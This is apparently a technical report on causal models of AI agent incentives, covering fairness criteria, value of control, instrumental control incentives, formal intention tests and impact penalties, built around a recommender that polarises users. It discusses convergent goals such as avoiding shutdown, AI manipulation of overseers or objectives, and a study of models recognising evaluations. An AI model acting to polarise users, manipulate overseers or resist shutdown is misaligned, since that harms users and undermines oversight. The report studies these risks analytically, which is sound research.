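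A university that thinks schooling is a legitimate basis for prediction could still object to the predictor under 0/1 loss, because it exaggerates the difference between the schools. A university that thinks unequal schooling is unjust would object under either loss, because the grades already reflect that injustice and predictions based on them would be unfair even if they didn't widen the gap.

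Even for someone who trusts the grades, it is a weak guarantee that predictions match the overall disparity in grades. *Equalised odds* requires predictions to be independent of the attribute among people with the same true outcome. Ashurst and colleagues show that for yes-or-no outcomes this rules out introduced total variation, but predictions can avoid introduced total variation without satisfying equalised odds. Among applicants who go on to get high grades, 97% of those with $R=1$ attended school 1, compared with 69% of those with $R=0$. A predictor that minimises squared error therefore still gives able applicants of one race lower predictions on average than equally able applicants of the other.

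### The cost of causal fairness constraints

Choosing which routes to forbid also determines how much a decision-maker loses by adopting a fair policy. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, study a college that can admit a limited share of its applicants. They consider decision-makers who all want more graduates but value diversity to different degrees. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if the college could adopt another policy that all of these decision-makers prefer.

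They proved that, under mild technical conditions, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated for almost every distribution of applicants. The result covers counterfactual fairness, which is a special case of path-specific fairness. An undominated policy ranks the applicants within each group and admits those above a cut-off, so only the cut-off for each group can be adjusted. The fairness definitions generally impose more conditions than there are cut-offs. If an undominated policy happens to meet them all, a small change in the distribution makes it fail at least one.

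A second theorem shows how restrictive the constraints can be. Its argument applies to the grade predictor if the predictor also observes race. In the earlier model, 60% of applicants follow their race to a school and the rest attend a fixed one. Suppose that applicants with $R=1$ from school 1 have the highest chance of a favourable prediction. If their race had been different, 75% of them would have attended school 0 and 25% school 1. Fairness requires their chance to equal the weighted average of the chances in those two situations, so both chances must also equal the maximum. The same reasoning for applicants with $R=0$ from school 0 shows that the remaining group, those with $R=1$ from school 0, must have the maximum chance too. Everyone must therefore have the same chance, whatever their school.

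Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated a college with 100,000 applicants and room for half of them. Under either counterfactual or path-specific fairness, the best policy was to admit every applicant with probability one half. Other policies produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group. If age were added as an input and had no causal connection to race, the college could select by age but still not by test score.

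The lottery depends on uncertainty about what each applicant's score would have been if their race were different. If a change of race would shift every score by the same amount, the college could set cut-offs that differ by that amount and still select on merit. Kusner and colleagues relied on a similar assumption for the law-school predictor that subtracts the part of each score predicted by race and sex. This helps explain why that predictor's error rose by only about 5%. Nilforoshan and colleagues think that uniform shifts are rare in practice. The second theorem does not cover versions of path-specific fairness that compare averages over broader groups of applicants, though policies that satisfy those versions are typically still dominated.

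A defender of causal fairness can reject the theorem's standard of comparison. The theorem covers only decision-makers who care about who graduates and how diverse the class is. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself for race to affect an applicant's chances by a certain route might knowingly accept fewer graduates to prevent it. That defence is harder to maintain when the constraint also reduces the number of students admitted from the group it was meant to protect.

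Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest putting the desired outcomes, including diversity, into the objective and optimising without a fairness constraint. They acknowledge that it would be difficult to estimate the effects of decisions and agree on the weights. The resulting policy would normally use a different cut-off for each group, so race would have a response incentive and value of information. The policy would fail counterfactual fairness and the combined criterion, even if it admitted more disadvantaged students than any policy that passed.

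## Instrumental control incentives

Response incentives, and the fairness criteria that build on them, concern what influences an agent's decision. The recommender's designers worry instead about what its decision will influence, and in particular whether it will polarise users to get clicks.

### Value of control

An older concept, *value of control*, gives part of the answer. It measures how much the best attainable score would rise if the decision-maker could set a variable. Shachter and Heckerman (2010), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, describe it as the most a decision-maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control the variable. Carey gives the example of a player who scores 1 for correctly guessing how an unseen coin has landed. The player averages 0.5 but would always score 1 if they could place the coin heads up, so controlling the coin is worth 0.5.

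Formally, the value of control of $X$ is

$$\max_{\pi,\,g^X}\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}_{g^X}] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}],$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the total utility and $g^X$ is any new function for $X$ that uses the same inputs as the old one. The agent can therefore make $X$ depend on its direct causes as well as fix it at one value. Suppose a garden sprinkler has a rain sensor but runs at random, and the plants do well only if it runs on dry days and stays off on wet ones. If half of all days are dry, fixing the sprinkler on or off gains nothing, but making it follow the sensor raises the share of good days from 0.5 to 1. Shachter and Heckerman call the gain from the best fixed value the *value of do*. Here it is zero, while the value of control is 0.5.

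The grade predictor has an accuracy of 0.9 when it observes high school and gender. Control of one more variable would have these effects:

| Variable the predictor may set | Best accuracy | Value of control |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, race or high school | 0.9 | 0 |
| Education or grade | 1 | 0.1 |

If the predictor could give every applicant the higher level of education, they would all get high grades and it would never be wrong.

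Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram admits positive value of control for a variable if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from that variable to a utility. Shachter had shown in 1986 that positive value of control requires such a path in the full diagram. Gender has a path to the utility through the predicted grade in the full diagram, but not in the minimal reduction, so only the newer criterion excludes gender.

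To see why the path is necessary, suppose the minimal reduction has none, and give $X$ any new function. The diagram stays the same, so some policy that uses only requisite observations is optimal in the modified model. Under that policy $X$ does not affect the score, so the policy scores just as well with the original function, and controlling $X$ cannot improve the best achievable score.

The proof of the other half builds a model in which control helps. If the path avoids the decision, $X$ is 0, the later variables copy it, and setting $X$ to 1 raises the score by 1. If the path passes through the decision, $X$ acts as the valve from the proof for response incentives, except that it starts closed. Opening it lets the agent recover the coin and raises its best score from 0 to 1.

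### Why value of control is a poor guide to behaviour

In the chess example from Carey and colleagues, the program cannot make its opponent resign. Suppose the program wins 60% of its games against an opponent who never resigns. Control of the resignation would be worth 0.4, the increase in its chance of winning, but this figure doesn't help predict which moves the program will choose.

The same problem arises in Everitt and colleagues' fuller recommender diagram, which includes the user's original opinions and the system's model of them. Both variables admit value of control, even though the choice of post cannot change either.

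Requiring that the decision also affect the variable isn't enough. Suppose the chess opponent may be calm, worried or resigned. The program's moves determine only whether they are calm or worried, which makes no difference to the result. The opponent's state has value of control because the program would benefit if they were resigned. The program also affects that state, but gains nothing by doing so.

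Value of control can also be zero for a variable that the agent already exploits fully. In the recommender example, the highest click probability in the table is 0.8, for a political post and a polarised user. Showing a political post already produces that combination, so the recommender would gain nothing from also being able to set the user's opinion, even though much of its score comes from changing that opinion.

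Value of control also assumes a direct intervention, one that affects other variables only through the variable it sets, but most real decisions have several effects. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate this with a wish on a monkey's paw, which affects a family's safety as well as its wealth. The recommender's post likewise changes the user's opinion and is also what the user chooses whether to click. We have to separate these two effects to find out whether the recommender gains by changing the opinion.

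### The definition

Everitt and colleagues separate them with the nested counterfactual $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$, the utility that would result if $X$ took the value $X_d$ that it has under another decision $d$ while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$ if, whichever optimal policy $\pi^*$ the agent follows, the following inequality holds for at least one alternative decision $d$ and at least one set $c$ of observed values that has positive probability:

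$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid c] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid c].$$

The observed values are called the decision's *context*. The recommender observes nothing, so it has only one context. Its optimal policy, the political post, scores 0.8. If $d$ is the apolitical post, the user would read the political post with a calm opinion, and the score would be 0.4. The two scores differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

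The calculation is similar when a post affects opinion only some of the time. Suppose a political post polarises 70% of users and an apolitical one polarises 10%. The political post is still optimal and now gets a click with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. If it polarised only 10% of users, as the apolitical post does, it would get a click with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44.

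#### The natural indirect effect

In Judea Pearl's terminology, as Everitt and colleagues note, the definition requires a non-zero *natural indirect effect* of the decision on utility through $X$. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) credits this measure to Robins and Greenland and shows how it fits into a decomposition of the total effect. With the original click table, switching from the apolitical post to the political one has these effects:

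| Effect on click probability | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Through opinion (natural indirect effect) | 0.8 − 0.4 | 0.4 |
| By other routes (natural direct effect) | 0.4 − 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Total | 0.8 − 0.5 | 0.3 |

The political post's whole advantage comes from polarising the user. If posts could not change opinions, the apolitical post would get more clicks.

The indirect effect depends on which post stays fixed. If the user reads the apolitical post, polarisation lowers the click probability from 0.5 to 0.3. The definition of the incentive fixes the decision that the optimal policy makes, which here is to show the political post. An experimenter who polarised users and then showed them apolitical posts would wrongly conclude that the recommender loses clicks by polarising people.

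Because nested counterfactuals combine two worlds, the same 2025 paper describes *interventional* effects as a substitute. They are computed by drawing $X$ at random from the distribution it would have under $d$, as in the calculation with 10% of users polarised. In the recommender, the two kinds of effect are equal because the noise terms are independent and nothing else connects the opinion to the click.

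### Contexts and alternative decisions

Carey and colleagues gave the definition above in 2020. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues instead defined the incentive in a particular context, so the context comes before the policy, and they did not specify whether the inequality must hold for some $d$ or for every $d$.

The inequality cannot be meant to hold for every $d$, because if $d$ is the decision that the policy already makes, $X_d$ equals $X$ and the two sides are equal. In their proof, Everitt and colleagues use one particular alternative, which fits the reading that the inequality only has to hold for some $d$.

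When there is only one decision, the order of the quantifiers over policies and contexts makes no difference. Suppose that in each context, at least one optimal policy has no effect on utility through $X$. We can combine these into one policy that, in each context, copies a policy with no effect there. The combined policy is optimal because its decision is best in every context, and it has no effect through $X$ in any of them. So if every optimal policy has an effect through $X$ in some context, there is a single context in which they all do.

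It does matter whether the policy or the alternative decision is chosen first. Suppose applicants see their predicted grades, and high predictions encourage them while low ones discourage them, so that every prediction comes true. Education now depends on the prediction, and every policy has an accuracy of 1 and is therefore optimal. But the predictor's accuracy still depends on its influence over education, because if an applicant with a high prediction had the education that a low prediction would have produced, the prediction would be wrong.

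No single alternative shows this for every policy. Switching to "predict high" changes nothing for a policy that always predicts high, and switching to "predict low" changes nothing for one that always predicts low. If one alternative had to work for all optimal policies, there would be no incentive on education. The 2020 definition lets the alternative depend on the policy, so under it there is an incentive. That seems the better result, since every policy relies on making its own predictions come true. This report uses "instrumental control incentive" in the 2020 sense from here on.

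### The graphical criterion

A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility that passes through $X$. The agent must be able to affect $X$, and $X$ must be able to affect the utility.

In the recommender, the path post → opinion → click means the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on the opinion and the click. In Carey and colleagues' lecture example, the lecturer can have one on attendance and test performance, but not on student illness, which affects attendance but is not affected by the lecturer's decision. The original grade predictor can have one only on accuracy. Adding an arrow from the predicted grade to education, as in the self-fulfilling example, makes the incentive possible on education and the grade as well.

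To prove that the path is necessary, suppose it is missing. Then either the decision has no directed path to $X$ or $X$ has no directed path to any utility. In the first case, $X$ takes the same value whatever the decision, so $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$ for every setting $\varepsilon$ of the noise. In the second, $X$ may change but the utility does not. Either way,

$$\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$$

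for every $d$ and $\varepsilon$, so the averages are equal in every context and there is no incentive.

This argument doesn't assume that the policy is optimal. If the criterion excludes a variable, no policy can change its score through that variable, so a badly trained system can't either. The guarantee for response incentives is weaker, because when a diagram excludes a response incentive on a variable, some optimal policies may still respond to that variable.

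To prove that the path is sufficient, take a diagram that contains one:

$$D = Z^0 \to Z^1 \to \cdots \to Z^n = U, \qquad \text{where } X \text{ is one of } Z^1, \ldots, Z^n.$$

Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and let every other variable be 0. The score then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1. If $X$ instead took the value it would have had under the decision 0, the later variables would copy that 0 and the score would be 0, so there is an instrumental control incentive on $X$.

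This proof needs only one bit, rather than the chain of coins used for response incentives, because the agent only has to pass a value forwards.

The criterion can also be applied without the minimal reduction. Any variable on the required path is downstream of the decision, so its path to the score cannot pass through an observation. So if a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable, it also admits positive value of control for that variable. This doesn't hold for individual models. In the recommender, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion, but its value of control is zero.

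### What the inequality includes and leaves out

The inequality doesn't imply that the influence is harmful. The lecturer can have an instrumental control incentive on attendance, because the lecturer affects test results partly by affecting how many students come. It also doesn't imply that the effect is large. If calm users clicked on political posts with probability 0.7999 instead of 0.4, there would still be an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

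The effect may even lower the agent's score. Suppose calm users click on political posts with probability 0.9, and the rest of the table stays the same. The political post is still optimal, with a click probability of 0.8, against 0.5 for the apolitical one, but that probability would be 0.9 if the post left users calm. The two sides of the inequality are therefore 0.9 and 0.8, so there is an incentive on opinion even though polarisation now reduces clicks. Carey introduces the concept as covering cases in which an agent can increase its expected utility by influencing a variable, which is narrower than the formal definition. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, come closer to the formal definition when they ask whether the agent could achieve a *different* utility if it could also set $X$ independently.

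Because the definition compares averages, effects on different people can cancel. Suppose calm users click on political posts with probability 0.6. Polarisation raises this to 0.9 for half of them and lowers it to 0.3 for the other half, and the recommender cannot tell the two groups apart. The average is 0.6 with or without polarisation, so there is no incentive on opinion, even though polarisation changes how likely every user is to click. If the recommender could observe which group a user belonged to, it would show political posts to the first group, who would click with probability 0.9, compared with 0.6 if they stayed calm. The extra observation would create the incentive, even if the designers added it only to make recommendations more relevant. The graphical criterion does not distinguish the two cases, because the path from post to opinion to click exists in both.

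The final utility usually has an instrumental control incentive too, because it lies at the end of the path. For the click, the nested counterfactual is the click probability under the apolitical post, and 0.5 differs from 0.8. The word "instrumental" fits badly here, since clicks are the recommender's objective and not a means to it. In the self-fulfilling example, however, education has an instrumental control incentive but accuracy does not, because every prediction scores 1.

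An agent has no instrumental control incentive on a variable if its influence on that variable does not affect its score. If calm and polarised users both clicked on political posts with probability 0.8, the recommender would still polarise everyone, but as a side effect. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if another variable serves as a proxy. Suppose political posts also make users angry, and only anger raises clicks. The recommender then has an incentive to make users angry, and the posts it uses to do so polarise them as reliably as if opinion itself affected clicks.

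The definition can miss means that duplicate each other. Suppose political posts make users both angry and anxious, and either emotion is enough to raise the click probability from 0.4 to 0.8. If the posts did not make users angry, users would still be anxious and click just as often, and vice versa. Neither emotion therefore has an instrumental control incentive, although the recommender would lose half its clicks if its posts caused neither. Carey's extension of the definition to sets of variables handles this case, because the set containing both emotions does have the incentive. The criterion for a set is a directed path from the decision to a utility through at least one of its members. An analyst who checks a model for manipulation should therefore test related variables together as well as one at a time.

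### Instrumental goals

Everitt and colleagues chose the word "instrumental" to recall the *instrumental goals* that Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom describe. An agent pursues these goals because they help it achieve something else. Writers on AI safety call such goals *convergent* if they would be useful to agents with many different final goals. The usual examples are gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. Carey points out that nobody had defined the idea formally and offers the instrumental control incentive as a definition.

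The incentive captures the central idea that controlling a variable serves as a means to a higher score. It also describes several informal worries in the same terms. Stuart Russell, for example, has suggested that an advanced system might manipulate its own objective function or its human overseer to obtain reward, and Everitt and colleagues interpret this as an instrumental control incentive on the objective or on the overseer's behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues consider it an advantage that the concept does not depend on an agent's internal workings. An analyst can apply it without knowing whether the system represents any goals, though the result can depend on what the analyst counts as the agent.

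An instrumental control incentive is defined for a single objective, so finding one doesn't show that a goal is convergent across many objectives. Suppose a robot decides each night whether to recharge its battery. If it is rewarded for delivering parcels the next day, and can't do so on a flat battery, there is an instrumental control incentive on the battery's charge. The same is true if it is rewarded for cleaning floors or guarding a door, but not if it is rewarded for standing still. To call charging a convergent goal, one would have to specify a range of objectives and find the incentive in most of them.

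Omohundro's claim is also that agents will try to survive, whereas an instrumental control incentive on survival doesn't show whether an agent would try to survive or to shut down. Suppose two robots can each choose whether to stay on. One scores 1 if it is still running at midnight, and the other scores 1 if it has switched itself off by then. Both have an instrumental control incentive on whether they are running, because each would score 0 if its power state were the one that the opposite choice would produce. Both also have the same diagram, decision → power state → score, so only the function that turns the power state into a score shows which robot would try to stay on.

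## Intended influence and side effects

An instrumental control incentive on a robot's power state does not specify whether the robot would try to stay on or switch off. In ordinary language, we make this distinction by saying that one robot intends to keep running and another intends to stop. We also distinguish what someone does on purpose from the side effects of doing it. Researchers have tried to capture both distinctions in causal models.

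### When a worse policy would have been good enough

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose a counterfactual test for whether an agent intended to affect a variable. Suppose the variable were certain to take the value that the agent's action gives it. If some alternative action would then be at least as good for the agent, the agent intended to affect the variable.

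*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to light the fire, so he intends to get the payment. If something else were going to destroy Alice's car, he would still want the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knows that it will burn.

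An agent may also have several reasons for an action, so that removing any one of them would not change its decision. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch, and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still gain 50 from Sibella's death, and vice versa. He would lose his reason to plant the bomb only if both were going to die anyway. The definition therefore uses a set of variables whose outcomes, if they were all going to happen anyway, would make an alternative good enough. The set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would be enough, and the agent intends to affect every variable in it. If only Rufus's death were worth anything to Louis, that death alone would form a minimal set, and Sibella's would be a side effect.

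The test's result can depend on which alternatives the analyst considers. Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics or one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. He values each school or clinic at 1, and each programme has an overhead of 1, so the first scores 8 and the second 6. If the 5 schools were certain anyway, the second programme would score 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, and he would switch. By the test, he then intends to support schools but not clinics, which seems wrong. If the only alternative is to do nothing, he would give up the first programme only if both the schools and the clinics were certain anyway, so he intends to support both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the analyst choose the alternatives and accept that people may disagree about the right choice.

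These definitions identify the variable that an agent intends to affect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define the intended outcome as the best value that the agent thinks this variable could take. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a recommender whose goal is a long watch time and whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The user falling asleep is the best outcome for the recommender, so the definition counts it as intended, even though the recommender cannot make anyone fall asleep. The definition does not count ordinary viewing as intended, although that is the outcome that explains the recommender's choice of content.

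Ward and colleagues' definition instead guarantees an outcome only under particular settings of the noise, and requires the set of those settings to be minimal too. This excludes settings in which the user falls asleep, because the outcome there is the same whatever the recommender shows. They prove that an agent's decision is an actual cause, in the agent's own model of the world, of everything the agent intentionally causes. The converse is false, since Bob's fire causes the loss of Alice's car without Bob intending it.

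### Adding the effect or taking it away

Carey calls this kind of intention *additive*, because the test adds the effect to a worse policy. He proposes a *subtractive* version, which tests whether the optimal policy would do as badly as the worse one if the effect were removed from it.

Let $\pi^*$ be the agent's policy, $\pi'$ an alternative with lower expected utility, and $Z$ a set of variables that includes $X$. Write $\mathcal{U}_{Z_\pi}$ for the total utility when the variables in $Z$ take the values they would have under $\pi$. There is additive intent to influence $X$ if

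$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\mathcal{U}_{Z_{\pi^*}}] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}],$$

and subtractive intent if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{Z_{\pi'}}] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\mathcal{U}],$$

where in each case no proper subset of $Z$ satisfies the inequality.

The two versions of intent give different results for the recommender, whose political post gets a click with probability 0.8 and whose apolitical post gets one with probability 0.5. If the user were going to be polarised anyway, the apolitical post would get a click with probability only 0.3. The recommender would still choose the political post, so it has no additive intent to polarise the user. It does have subtractive intent, because if the political post did not polarise the user, that post's click probability would fall to 0.4 and the recommender would choose the apolitical post instead.

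The subtractive test's result seems right here, because the political post is the better choice only if it polarises people. The additive test misses this because the recommender needs both the polarised user and the political post.

The table below varies the click probabilities for the two cases that never ordinarily occur and keeps the other two probabilities at 0.8 and 0.5. All four recommenders therefore behave identically, showing the political post, polarising everyone and getting a click 80% of the time.

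| Political post, calm user | Apolitical post, polarised user | Additive intent to polarise | Subtractive intent to polarise | Instrumental control incentive on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes | No | No |

In the third row, polarisation raises the click probability from 0.6 to 0.8, which is enough for an instrumental control incentive. But the political post would be the better choice even without that gain, so polarisation is not the reason for choosing it. In the last row, polarisation does not raise the political post's click probability. Additive intent is present only because polarised users would have clicked even more on something else. An analyst worried about manipulation should therefore not rely on the additive version alone.

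### One graphical criterion, different questions

Ward and colleagues proved that a diagram admits their kind of intention if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility. This is also the criterion for an instrumental control incentive. Carey extended the result to subtractive intent.

The proofs resemble those for the instrumental control incentive. Without the path, fixing $X$ at its value under another policy does not change the score. Any set that passes the test with $X$ would also pass without it, so no minimal set contains $X$ and there is no intent. If the path exists, the earlier model in which the score copies a decision of 0 or 1 through $X$ shows that both kinds of intent are possible. In that model, choosing 0 would score 1 if $X$ stayed at 1, and choosing 1 would score 0 if $X$ stayed at 0.

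In particular models, as the table shows, one concept can still apply without the other, because an instrumental control incentive requires only that the score change, by any amount, while intent requires the change to close the gap between two policies. An instrumental control incentive must also hold under every optimal policy, whereas intent concerns the policy the agent actually follows, which Ward and colleagues allow to be suboptimal.

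Because subtractive intent uses a minimal set, it can apply to an outcome that has no instrumental control incentive. In the earlier example, political posts cause both anger and anxiety, and either is enough to win the extra clicks, so neither emotion has an instrumental control incentive. The political post would do worse than the apolitical post if it caused neither emotion, but not if it caused just one. The two emotions therefore form a minimal set, and there is subtractive intent to cause each of them.

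Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues repeat an example from philosophy in which a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because in his model of the world the pedestrian and the uncle are different people. A definition of intent therefore uses the agent's own model, while an instrumental control incentive concerns the real environment.

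Suppose the recommender's own model lacked the arrow from opinion to click, as a diagram fitted to its logs might. The recommender would then have no intention to polarise users, because its model would contain no path through opinion. The real environment would still contain the instrumental control incentive, and the recommender's behaviour and the harm to users would be the same as if its model included the arrow.

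The choice of variables can change which outcomes count as intended, even when the agent's beliefs are correct. In a version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before reaching five others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that if the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the person intends the death.

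### Testing intention in trained systems

The causal model inside a trained system is hard to read, so Ward and colleagues also define *behavioural intention*. A system intends an outcome in this sense if it changes its policy on learning that the outcome is certain, with the same requirement of minimal sets. The system must learn this before it chooses its policy, whereas for a response incentive the intervention comes after the policy is fixed.

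Behavioural and additive intention provably coincide for an agent that would choose an optimal policy under every possible intervention and that departs from its alternative policy only for a strictly higher score. The second condition is needed because policies can tie. If a click were certain whatever the recommender showed, the recommender could keep showing political posts without lowering its score, and an observer would see no change in its behaviour.

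Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They gave it a prompt, then added a statement that some outcome had already happened or would happen, and checked whether the meaning of the reply changed.

| Task | Added to the prompt | Original reply | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack | An ambulance is coming | Call for emergency help and do not self-treat | Chew an aspirin, unless allergic |
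| Get the user to say "banana" | The user says "banana" | Hints at a long yellow fruit | Agrees that it is a good choice |
| Get the user to say "banana" | The user says "apple" | Hints at a long yellow fruit | Goes on hinting at a yellow fruit |
| Translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 | The user already knows how to make C-4 | Translates them | Refuses |

They conclude from this evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help and to say "banana", but not to say "apple". In another dialogue, they told the model that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. The model wrote that it needed the user to say "monkey" first, hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, and moved on to "banana" once the user had mentioned a monkey. They count getting the user to say "monkey" as an intended instrumental goal.

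Ward and colleagues demonstrate each case with a single dialogue and report no repeated runs or success rates, although they note that replies can depend on subtle features of the prompt. The "apple" prompt is a useful control because it shows that an extra remark about fruit is not enough to stop the hints. The aspirin case has no such control. Knowing that an ambulance is coming changes what advice is sensible, and the new reply might come from that rather than from a goal having been achieved.

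The translation case is a more instructive failure. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped helping once it learned that the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what it was translating until the new sentence mentioned C-4, like the driver who does not recognise his uncle, or that it may have recognised the instructions from the start and the sentence changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. On either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, which is a risk for any test that rewrites prompts.

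They also reinterpret other researchers' experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end kept running to the end even when the researchers placed the coin in front of them. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for their behaviour. Agents trained with coins in varied places changed course to collect the coin, so for them getting it was intended. The researchers could move the coin without altering anything else, which makes this evidence cleaner than the evidence from the dialogues. Checking every minimal set of outcomes, as the definition requires, would still be infeasible.

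The behavioural test misses the same case as additive intent. If an auditor guaranteed that users would be polarised, the original recommender would still show political posts and would pass. A better test for this system would guarantee that users stay calm. The political post would then get 0.4 and the apolitical one 0.5, so an optimal recommender would switch to the apolitical post, revealing that it had relied on polarising users.

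*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a later method that gives one recorded run of an autonomous agent two scores, an "intention quotient" and a measure of agency. If the agency score is too low, or the quotient falls between two thresholds, the evidence counts as inconclusive. The analyst then generates a batch of similar counterfactual scenarios, recomputes both scores over all of them, and repeats this until the evidence is sufficient or the number of scenarios reaches a limit.

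Even a reliable result might not justify the word "intends". *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that studies of AI scheming often use mental vocabulary that their findings do not support. One such study asked models whether a transcript came from an evaluation, found they answered better than chance, and described this as "evaluation awareness". Ward and colleagues think a testable definition avoids this problem because it specifies exactly what a claim of intention means. That helps only if readers keep to the stated meaning, since the definition covers any system that adapts when an outcome is certain, such as a thermostat when the room is already warm.

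### Impact incentives

A system can do harm without intending it in any of these senses. Suppose the recommender records the click before the user's opinion shifts. The post still affects both the click and the opinion, but the arrow from opinion to click disappears, and users are always calm when they decide whether to click. Suppose also that calm users click on political posts with probability 0.6 and, as before, on apolitical posts with probability 0.5.

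The recommender still shows the political post and polarises everyone. No path runs from the post through opinion to the click, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on opinion and does not intend to influence it. With the original figure of 0.4 for political posts, the same change in timing would have made the apolitical post optimal and left users calm.

Carey defines the *impact incentive* to cover such cases. It compares what happens under optimal policies with what would happen under a baseline policy $\pi'$, such as always showing the apolitical post. Let $X^{\pi}(\varepsilon)$ be the value of $X$ under policy $\pi$ and noise $\varepsilon$, let $\delta$ be a measure of distance between values, and let $c \ge 0$ be a threshold. There is an impact incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

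$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(X^{\pi^*}(\varepsilon),\, X^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big)\big] > c.$$

Here $X$ can be any variable other than the decision. (Carey's printed definition allows only variables that the decision cannot affect, but his theorem shows this must be a mistake.) In the new recommender, let the distance be 1 if the two opinions differ and 0 if they match. The political post polarises every user and the baseline polarises none, so the average distance is 1, and there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 1.

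A diagram admits an impact incentive on $X$ if and only if $X$ and some utility both descend from the decision, though they need not lie on the same path. If the decision cannot affect $X$, then $X$ is the same under every policy. If the decision cannot affect any utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, whose distance from itself is zero. If the decision can affect both, an impact incentive arises when, for example, $X$ and the utility each copy a decision of 0 or 1 and the baseline always chooses 0. Every optimal policy then chooses 1, which changes $X$ from 0 to 1.

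This condition is weaker than the one for an instrumental control incentive, so at least as many variables satisfy it in any diagram. In a particular model, however, an instrumental control incentive can exist without an impact incentive. In the earlier example of self-fulfilling predictions, there is an instrumental control incentive on education. But every policy is optimal, including whatever baseline the analyst chooses, so there is no impact incentive on education.

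Whether an effect is a side effect or a means can also depend on what the analyst counts as the agent. Carey gives the example of Q-learning, in which a system learns to estimate each action's reward and then picks the action with the highest estimate. A Q-learning version of the original recommender would learn estimates of 0.8 for the political post and 0.5 for the apolitical one. If the whole learner is the agent, its utility is the click, and the user's opinion lies on the path to the click. If the agent is only the component that picks the highest estimate, its utility is that estimate, which is unaffected by anything that later happens to the user. Polarisation then looks like a side effect, although the estimate is 0.8 only because polarised users click more.

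### Penalising impact

An *impact measure* is a penalty that a designer adds to an agent's objective to discourage such effects. Carey cites proposals by Armstrong and Levinstein in 2017 and by Krakovna and colleagues in 2018. In the simplest form, the agent maximises

$$\mathcal{U} - \lambda\,\delta(X, X'),$$

where $X'$ is the baseline value of the protected variable and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. An optimal policy for this objective has the smallest average impact possible for the utility it achieves, since a policy with equal utility and less impact would score higher.

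In the side-effect variant, the political post scores $0.6 - \lambda$ and the apolitical post 0.5, so the recommender stops polarising people once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.1. An objective that left out effects through opinion would not help, because none of the recommender's clicks come through opinion.

The recommender previously had nothing to gain by controlling the user's opinion, but the penalty creates an instrumental control incentive to do so. The penalty is a new utility with an arrow from opinion, so a path now runs from the post through opinion to the score. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the recommender shows the apolitical post and scores 0.5. If it still showed that post but the user's opinion were what the political post would have made it, the score would be 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

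How it uses that control depends on the baseline. Suppose that news from elsewhere polarises 20% of users after they have clicked, unless the recommender shows them a soothing post, which gets a click with probability 0.45 and keeps everyone calm. The designer could measure distance from a fixed ideal, in which everyone is calm, or from the opinion that each user would have had after an apolitical post. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the scores are:

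| Post | Click probability | Users polarised | Score against the fixed ideal | Score against the apolitical post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.6 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Apolitical | 0.5 | 20% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
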